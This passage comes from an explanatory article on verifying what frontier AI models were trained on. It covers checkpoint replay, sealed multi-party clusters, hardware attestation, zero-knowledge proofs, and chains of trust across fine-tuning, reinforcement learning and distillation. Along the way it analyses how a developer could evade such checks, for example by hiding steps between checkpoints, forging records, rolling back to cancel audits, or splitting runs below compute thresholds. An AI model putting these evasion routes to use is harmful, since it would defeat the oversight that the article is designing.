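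Measuring how far the weights moved in each stretch should help. Suppose the developer had hidden 50 extra steps in the original segment. These would have shifted the final weights by 5% to 22% of the distance covered in the segment, depending on how much the steps pushed in the same direction. On the same assumptions, an honest 10-step stretch covers 1% to 10%. The final stretch would therefore have to cover roughly two to five times its normal distance, and the verifier could choose it for replay. If the developer spread the discrepancy over all 100 stretches, none would stand out, but each would fail an exact replay. Two or three hidden steps might still go undetected, and nobody appears to have tested the method.

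### Three clusters that check one another

Cankaya doesn't expect any single computer to satisfy two rival states. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the distribution of impurities in the silicon, and the change is almost impossible to see even under an electron microscope. Specialists in nuclear arms control spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

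Cankaya's design uses at least three small clusters, with hardware and software from different suppliers. The developer trusts one, the verifier another and a third party the last. All of them stand inside the developer's data centre, sealed off from the outside. A check would work as follows:

1. The verifier sends the hashes it wants to test over a link that physically carries signals in only one direction. The developer watches the link for anything coming back.
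2. The developer supplies the matching files. Optical splitters, which are simply fused glass fibres, send identical copies to all three clusters.
3. Each cluster checks the files against the hashes, repeats the computation and screens the content.
4. The clusters compare their verdicts, and nothing leaves unless they agree.
5. The developer's equipment converts the outgoing light signal to electricity and back again, which removes anything hidden in the light itself. A copy returns to the sender, which can confirm that the message hasn't changed.

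If no files are suspicious, the output may contain only the hashes the verifier asked about. Otherwise, it can identify the suspicious files by their hashes.

Each cluster can also use fast commercial chips that nobody trusts. A much simpler device controls them and gives them the inputs of a computation but not the result the developer claims, so a compromised chip can't just return that result.

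Each side therefore has to trust only its own machines and a few optical parts that both can inspect under a microscope. But the design fails if all three clusters share a flaw. A cluster working for the verifier could also return a wrong verdict on purpose, and the resulting disagreement would leak one bit. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance how many such failures they will tolerate, since even a few leaked bits could matter. Replaying on all three clusters also raises the cost of checking 1% of the example run from about $1 million to about $3 million.

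Nobody has built the whole design, but parts of it have precedents. Systems built for inspecting nuclear warheads analyse secret radiation measurements inside a sealed unit and show inspectors only whether the warhead passed.

### Certificates from the hardware

Hardware attestation avoids replay. A protected part of the computer records which software is running, along with its inputs and outputs, and signs the record with a key that the owner can't read. The verifier checks the signature and learns only hashes.

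*Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes a demonstration by the non-profit Future of Life Institute and the start-up Mithril Security that used a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component found in most servers. The module records hashes of the firmware and important system files as the machine starts, so a change to any of them would show. The module then links the training code and data to the resulting weights in a signed certificate. Anyone with the data can hash it and confirm that it matches the certificate.

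If this worked for a whole frontier run, the certificate would cover every step, so a developer could not hide undeclared data in a segment that sampling might miss. It would also remove the need for bit-exact training.

The demonstration covered only fine-tuning on rented machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud. It needed data that was publicly available online, so it didn't test whether a developer could keep its data secret. No outside party had audited the system, and Aguirre and Millet say its robustness was still untested.

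The verifier also has to trust whoever made the protected hardware, and possibly the cloud company that operates it. Such hardware has a mixed security record. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report that counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's security features for protected hardware. In 2020, a graduate student used a laptop to break an Intel TPM that had a high security rating. A developer that owns the machines can also take as long as it likes to attack them physically. Many chip flaws can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

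Attestation may be good enough when a domestic regulator is checking a company that has little to gain from breaking into its own servers. It's much less convincing against a government that can break hardware or pressure its manufacturer. Britain's AI Security Institute has used protected hardware in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. The pilot tested a model's safety confidentially and did not verify its training.

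### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For training, the statement would be that a certain program, run on committed data, turned one committed set of weights into the next. The developer would produce the proof, and the verifier could check it in seconds on an ordinary computer. Neither side would have to trust the other's machines, a chip manufacturer or a secure facility.

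The verifier's work can be small because checking an answer is often easier than computing it. Suppose a developer says that multiplying the matrix A by the matrix B gives C, where A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), B has (5, 6) and (7, 8), and C has (19, 22) and (43, 50). The verifier picks random numbers, such as r = (1, 2), and computes Br = (17, 23) and then A(Br) = (63, 143). This matches Cr, which is also (63, 143). If the developer had written 51 instead of 50, Cr would be (63, 145) and the check would fail. For large matrices, the check takes far fewer operations than repeating the multiplication. Zero-knowledge systems use related checks and also hide the numbers.

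Such checks need exact arithmetic, but training rounds at every step. The two sides of the comparison would round differently, so an honest developer would fail the check. Most systems therefore convert the model to whole numbers first, so the proof covers a slightly different computation from the one the GPUs performed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider that acceptable for proving a model's output, but not for proving what happened in a training run.

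*zkDL* (2023) introduced what it calls the first zero-knowledge proof of deep-learning training. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) reports that proving one update of a 10-million-parameter network takes under a second. Progress with language models has mainly been in fine-tuning. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that VeriLoRA takes two to four minutes to prove one LoRA step for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Proving a LoRA step is much easier than proving a pretraining step because LoRA leaves the original weights frozen. Even so, the proof for a 7-billion-parameter model involves about 2.9 terabytes of intermediate data, which fits on one GPU only because the program handles the layers one at a time.

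Baker and colleagues estimated that proving an entire training run would cost about 500,000 times as much as the run itself. At that rate, proving every step of the example run would cost $50 trillion, and proving a single step, which costs $100 to compute, would cost $50 million. They also pointed out that existing methods would reveal the model's architecture, because the verifier needs to know which computation the proof is about.

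Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues replied in June 2026 that both problems come from the design of earlier systems. In their design, the verifier challenges a sample of the hashed steps. The developer reruns each one on ordinary GPUs and feeds the results into a public checking program. For each matrix multiplication, the program recomputes 4,605 randomly chosen entries using the GPU's rounding and confirms that the inputs match the earlier hashes. If 1% of the entries were wrong, the chance of missing all of them would be about 1 in 10²⁰.

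The checking program reads the architecture from a private file, and the verifier sees only the file's hash. The verifier can still infer the number of layers and the model's approximate size. The finished proof is about 200 kilobytes.

The design could also directly verify claims about data filtering. Before training, the developer would commit to a limit on the share of its data that a public classifier flags. During the run, it would prove that the flagged share of a random sample stays within that limit, without revealing the documents. Because the classifier would have to be public, a developer could rewrite hazardous documents until they passed.

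Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that proving a full step of a 405-billion-parameter model would take seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost about $14,000. They estimate that a realistic mixture of small and large challenges over a whole run would cost $326,000, or 0.33% of a $100 million budget. The main saving comes from checking only a sample of the entries, which cuts the work by a factor of about 82,000.

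Their figure for a full step assumes a batch of 2,048 tokens, while a step of the example run has 15 million. The larger batch makes the gradients much more expensive to prove, because each gradient entry is a sum over all the tokens in the batch. By the same method, proving a full step of the example run would cost around $3 million. A verifier looking only for hidden text could check far fewer entries, since hidden text changes nearly all of them, and that might lower the cost.

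They expect a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for specially designed chips. But so far they have measured mainly the slowdown from deterministic training, and have only estimated the overhead of the proofs. The riskiest of the 13 open problems they list is that nobody has proved the backward pass, the part of training that computes the gradients, for a full language model in the arithmetic that GPUs use. They aim to demonstrate this first at 1 million parameters, and say a fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign the protocol.

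### Proofs about the finished model

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes proving how well the trained model performs, which avoids the computation needed to prove the training itself. The verifier first chooses a measure, such as how well the model predicts text. The verifier reveals the test text only after the developer has committed to the weights, so the developer can't adjust the model to it. The developer then proves the committed model's score on that text without revealing the weights.

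The amount of computation doesn't depend on how long training took. On one GPU, with 512 tokens of text, proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Verification took less than half a second. These times come from measuring the operations separately, and they leave out some parts of the model. The verifier also has to know the architecture, and the proof uses a copy of the weights rounded to whole numbers.

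The time needed for proofs about finished models is falling quickly. Xia and colleagues list a 2024 system that took 0.39 seconds per token for a 13-billion-parameter model, and a recent system, Attestable, that takes 0.019 seconds per token for a 31-billion-parameter model. The two were timed on different tasks and hardware, so the comparison is only rough.

Such a proof can't verify a list of training documents. It could show that a model predicts virology papers badly, but the developer might have trained on those papers and later suppressed the knowledge. The verifier could learn more by asking for the same score at many committed checkpoints. A sudden improvement on pathogen text between two of them would be a reason to replay that segment, and the developer wouldn't have to reveal any weights. No one seems to have tried this.

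| Method | What the parties must trust | Main weakness | Largest public demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted cluster | The cluster's chips and the guards around it | Hidden functions in the chips | None for replaying training |
| Three clusters | Their own machines and simple optical parts | A flaw that all three share | None |
| Hardware attestation | The hardware manufacturer, and the cloud company if there is one | Physical attacks and design flaws | Fine-tuning on public data in a commercial cloud |
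| Zero-knowledge proof of training | The cryptography and a public checking program | Cost, so only a sample of steps | One LoRA step at 13 billion parameters |
| Zero-knowledge proof about the finished model | The same | Does not cover the training data | Separate operations at 13 billion parameters |

### Strict checks and willing developers

Verification needs developers' cooperation, which stricter checks could discourage. Shavit cites arms control research suggesting that the most stringent verification measures may make states less likely to comply. Replaying 1% of each run at every large developer may well do more good than requiring a 10% replay that half of them refuse to accept.

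The opposite worry is that weak checks are worthless or even harmful. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point to the Biological Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1975 without a verification system. The Soviet Union joined it but still ran a large secret weapons programme for years afterwards. Similarly, a developer might pass a weak check on training data and then cite the result to justify releasing a model's weights.

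Much of this conflict goes away if the verifier doesn't have to see the files. A replay on a trusted cluster is as strict as one with full access, but it reveals only whether the run passed. Secrecy is therefore a good reason to withhold checkpoints but a poor reason to refuse a replay. Losing training speed is harder to avoid, because sealed clusters and sampled zero-knowledge proofs both work best with deterministic training, which may slow the whole run by several percent even if the verifier checks only a few steps.

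The test weakens only slightly if the developer keeps the files on site, approves the types of questions and limits the answers to pass or fail. But it loses nearly all its value if the verifier relies on statistics the developer reports about its own run instead of replay, and those statistics still show a rival how well the training went.

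## Which stages of training do the checkpoints miss?

Replay covers only the steps between the first and last committed checkpoints. A model may have learned from undeclared data before the first, if the developer started from an existing model, or after the last, during fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers also restart runs, go back to earlier checkpoints and split one run into several models. Shorter intervals between checkpoints don't help with any of this, but extra records can fill many of the gaps.

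### Inherited weights

Jia and colleagues note that developers often start from weights that already work well on other data. A record of the new run then contains nothing about that data. In the ownership disputes they considered, a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps, show the record of those steps, and claim that the stolen weights were a lucky random start.

Their remedy is a chain of trust. A developer that starts from existing weights must also supply the record of the run that produced them, and so on back to randomly initialized weights. The verifier keeps a list of the records it has already checked, so it only has to audit a widely used base model once.

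The chance that the verifier accepts the whole chain is the product of the chances for each run in it:

P(accept chain) = P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₙ

If hardware noise makes an honest developer fail 5% of audits, a model with three runs in its history passes all three audits only 86% of the time. Exact replay mostly removes this problem. Auditing the other runs thoroughly doesn't compensate for a weak audit of the run that contains the undeclared data. If that audit has a 10% chance of finding the data, so does the audit of the whole chain.

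A developer that builds on another company's model may be unable to document the resulting model's full training history. Cursor's *Composer 2.5* announcement says its coding model was built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot. Cursor puts its own additional training and reinforcement learning at 85% of the model's compute. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists the extra pretraining and fine-tuning data as undisclosed. Even with perfect records of its own work, Cursor could not document what Moonshot had trained on. If Moonshot did not commit to its checkpoints at the time, nobody can do so now, and a verifier would have to certify the model as having an unverified base.

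A base model can also stay in use for a long time. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI used the base model of GPT-4o for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. A regime that lets developers delete checkpoints after a few days should therefore audit the base model while the files exist, and keep the result with the hash of the final weights.

The verifier has to confirm that the initial weights were random. Jia and colleagues test each layer statistically against the distribution the developer says it used. But Choi and colleagues warn that such tests are loose enough for an attacker to choose convenient initial weights that look random. A strict test would reject honest developers. For example, if each of 100 layers has a 1% chance of failing by accident, 63% of honest runs would fail in at least one layer.

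Choi and colleagues' seed rule avoids both problems, because the verifier can regenerate the starting weights and compare them exactly. If they match and Adam's running averages are zero, no earlier training went into the model. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a "genesis proof" that also ties the committed architecture, data and starting weights to the physical cluster.

### Restarts, branches and split runs

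Replaying the first segment after each restart handles crashes, but a rollback is more complicated. Engineers may notice that the loss has jumped, return to a checkpoint from the previous day, and continue with a lower learning rate or without a suspect batch of data. Some steps then have two sets of hashes, one from the discarded attempt and one from the attempt that was kept.

For each rollback, the developer would have to record the hash of the state it returned to, the time, and any change to the data or settings. It should also keep the hashes of the discarded steps. If the verifier has already drawn a segment to audit, the audit should go ahead even if the developer then discards that segment. Otherwise the developer could cancel an audit by rolling back.

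Some branches become separate models. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) describes how the Allen Institute trained its Olmo 3 models at 7 and 32 billion parameters. At each size, a single base model went through pretraining and several later stages, then split into an instruction-following version and a reasoning version. The records of these models form a tree, and each model's history is the path from the random initial weights to its final weights. A branch that the developer says it abandoned should stay in the register, so that the developer has to cite it for any later model trained from it.

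A developer could also report one long run as several short ones, which could keep each below a law's compute threshold. If the developer reported the example run of 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations as four equal runs, each would take 0.9 × 10²⁵, just under the 10²⁵ at which the EU presumes a systemic risk. The verifier can detect the split from the chain of trust, because only the first of the four runs starts from random weights, and can then add up the compute of every run in the model's history. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model, the stages after the base model took about 97,000 of the 1.22 million total GPU-hours, so a rule that counted only those stages would miss 92% of the compute.

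A developer may have honest reasons to train in instalments, such as new data arriving during the run. Choi and colleagues extend their seed rule to this case by generating a new seed from each new dataset. Each dataset must be large enough that the developer can't try seeds until it gets a data order it likes. Twelve documents would be too few, because they have only 479 million possible orders, while the 32-bit number that the developer chooses can take 4.3 billion values.

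If the developer made no commitments during training, memorization can help test whether the checkpoints come from a single run. When Choi and colleagues joined two GPT-2 runs, the checkpoints after the join showed no lasting memorization of the training text from before it.

### Fine-tuning, merging and distillation

Moonshot's claim about cyberattack material, described at the beginning, presumably concerned post-training, so a check that stopped at the end of pretraining would have missed that stage. Commitments should therefore continue until release.

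Ordinary fine-tuning is the easiest stage to add, because the dataset exists beforehand and *ReplayAudit* has shown exact replay at this stage. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a cryptographic alternative. The developer commits to a manifest that lists the permitted data, usage quotas, the sampling rule and the training settings. Each step's proof contains the hashes of the states before and after that step, and the system combines these proofs into one that ends with the hash of the final model.

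Developers sometimes merge models by averaging their weights. The merged model doesn't come from a sequence of training steps, but the verifier can check it by repeating the average if it has the hashes of all the parent models, the formula, and a complete record for each parent. When a developer rounds the weights to fewer bits before release, the rounded file no longer matches the last hash from training, and the verifier can check it the same way, by repeating the rounding.

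In distillation, a model learns from the output of another model. The student may start from random weights and still acquire much of what the teacher learned, so the chain of trust for weights doesn't cover this transfer. Distillation is common. For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute used about 4.9 million GPU-hours on AMD chips to generate synthetic data for the later stages of training. A verifier can scan such text for hazardous content, like any other data, and confirm by replay that the student trained on it. To learn what the teacher trained on, the verifier would also need the teacher's training record.

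### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model writes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the training program updates the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The updated model then writes the next attempts. The developer can't hash these attempts before training because the weights that will generate them don't exist yet. Choi and colleagues therefore exclude reinforcement learning from their protocol.

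The developer could instead commit to each batch of attempts as the model produces it. The text would take little storage. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model trained on about 18.7 billion tokens in this stage, or 75 gigabytes at 4 bytes per token. The commitment would prove that the text existed at a certain time, and replaying the weight update could confirm that it followed from that text.

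It would not prove that the model wrote the text, because someone could have added documents to the batch, or generated many batches and kept the most convenient one. Researchers have forged training records for small networks, and reinforcement learning lacks the fixed data order that prevents this in pretraining.

Before the stage begins, the developer could commit, in place of the text, to everything that determines it: the starting weights, the list of tasks, the grader's code and the random seeds. If generation, grading and updates are all exactly repeatable, these inputs allow only one sequence of attempts. The grader matters as much as the text because it determines which behaviour the model learns.

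Reproducing a model's outputs exactly is easier than reproducing its training exactly. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that NVIDIA chips can reproduce a model's output bit for bit without running slower, provided the software avoids one type of operation and the developer keeps a record of the setup. The only part of that record that must be updated as the chips run is the number of requests they processed together at each step. The slower deterministic mode for weight updates may also matter less here, because in the Olmo 3 runs the chips that computed updates spent about 75% of their time waiting for new attempts.

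The verifier then has to repeat the generation as well as the update, and generation used 87% of the energy in the reasoning model's separate post-training. Repeating 1% of those stages would take about 970 GPU-hours, or about $3,900 at the price used earlier. This is affordable, but two features of real systems complicate it:

- To save time, the Olmo 3 software replaced the weights while the model was still writing, so one attempt could come from several versions of the model. The developer would have to record which version wrote which tokens.
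- Models increasingly practise with tools such as web search, and some scores come from people or outside models. Nobody can regenerate those replies. The developer has to store them, and the verifier can check their content but not easily their origin.

Some post-training proceeds in rounds instead. In each round, the model generates a new set of answers, a grader scores them, and the developer trains on the result (Lambert, 2026, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*). If the developer finishes each set before training on it, Choi and colleagues' rule for data in instalments should apply, although it doesn't show where the answers came from.

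The share of a model's training that falls into this stage varies widely, and few figures are public. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* calls the data on scaling reinforcement learning thin. Morrison and colleagues report that reinforcement learning took about 17% of the compute for Olmo 3, including experiments and failed runs. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), the best share for a model with only 20 million parameters rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. Cursor's figure of 85% for Composer 2.5 is the highest, but it includes further pretraining on code. If the share keeps growing, audits of pretraining alone will miss more and more of what shapes a model.

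### Machines outside the declared run

When a developer makes a claim about one model's training data, training on hidden machines poses the same sampling problem as any other use of undeclared data, because the resulting weights would have to enter the declared run between two commitments. But the declared run's checkpoints can't help verify a claim that the developer has trained no other model, or none above a certain size.

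Baker and colleagues divide that problem in two. The verifier has to account for the use of every known data centre, and also establish that nobody is hiding data centres or large scattered collections of chips. At known sites, it could compare the declared computing with a total estimated from power meters and other sensors. Finding hidden sites would depend on intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and interviews with staff.

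Even at known sites, most of the computing is not part of a final run. Development, including experiments and failed runs, took 82% of the GPU-hours for Olmo 3, not counting the synthetic data. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* finds the same pattern at commercial companies, and Morrison and colleagues cite an estimate that the final runs' share was 10% to 23% at three of them. A verifier can't treat everything outside the declared run as suspicious, so it needs a way to recognize harmless work.

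*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* starts from the difference between running a finished model and training one. Anyone with the frozen weights can reproduce an answer from its prompt, which is at most a few megabytes of text, with a modest amount of computing. Reproducing a training step requires the state left by all the previous steps, which in the example run is 4.8 terabytes, about a million times as much as a million tokens of text. The paper calls this property of ordinary use, which frontier training lacks, "compartmentalization". It proposes protocols for checking the property without revealing confidential information, and argues that no data centre could pass while carrying out a frontier training run, even with algorithms designed to evade the check.

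Small runs are harder to rule out. Training the example run's model on the 300 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used would cost only about $2,000. Reinforcement learning is also hard to distinguish from ordinary generation, because most of its computing is generation with weights fixed between updates. A regime would therefore also have to record every new set of weights loaded into a monitored data centre.

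Accounting also needs evidence that doesn't come from the developer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that a developer could otherwise commit to a consistent record of computations that never took place. They propose taps on the network or, as an interim measure, SmartNICs, which are network cards with their own processors. Xia and colleagues found no published SmartNIC design that commits to the training data passing through it. Neither taps nor SmartNICs would capture traffic between chips inside one server. The random chip snapshots Shavit proposed would provide evidence from the chips themselves but require new firmware.

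### What the published schemes leave out

| Scheme | Intended for | What its designers exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Training from random or existing weights | Use of the finished model |
| Choi and colleagues | Training on data known in advance | Reinforcement learning, other online learning, and models trained together |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Pretraining of dense models | Mixtures of experts, reinforcement learning, training across data centres, and traffic inside a server |
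| Baker and colleagues | Thousands of chips used for months | Smaller-scale computing |

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes hashing all information that enters or leaves a data centre. It does not cover finding hidden data centres or hidden collections of chips.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect they can add the missing cases without redesigning their system. Until they do, the system would not apply to models such as Beam and Kimi K2. They argue that dense pretraining is the right place to start because every later version of a model depends on it.

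When a run is spread across several data centres, some methods have each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the changes are averaged. A checkpoint of the averaged model doesn't show what each copy trained on, so the developer would have to commit to every site's state before each averaging, and the verifier would have to sample sites as well as segments.
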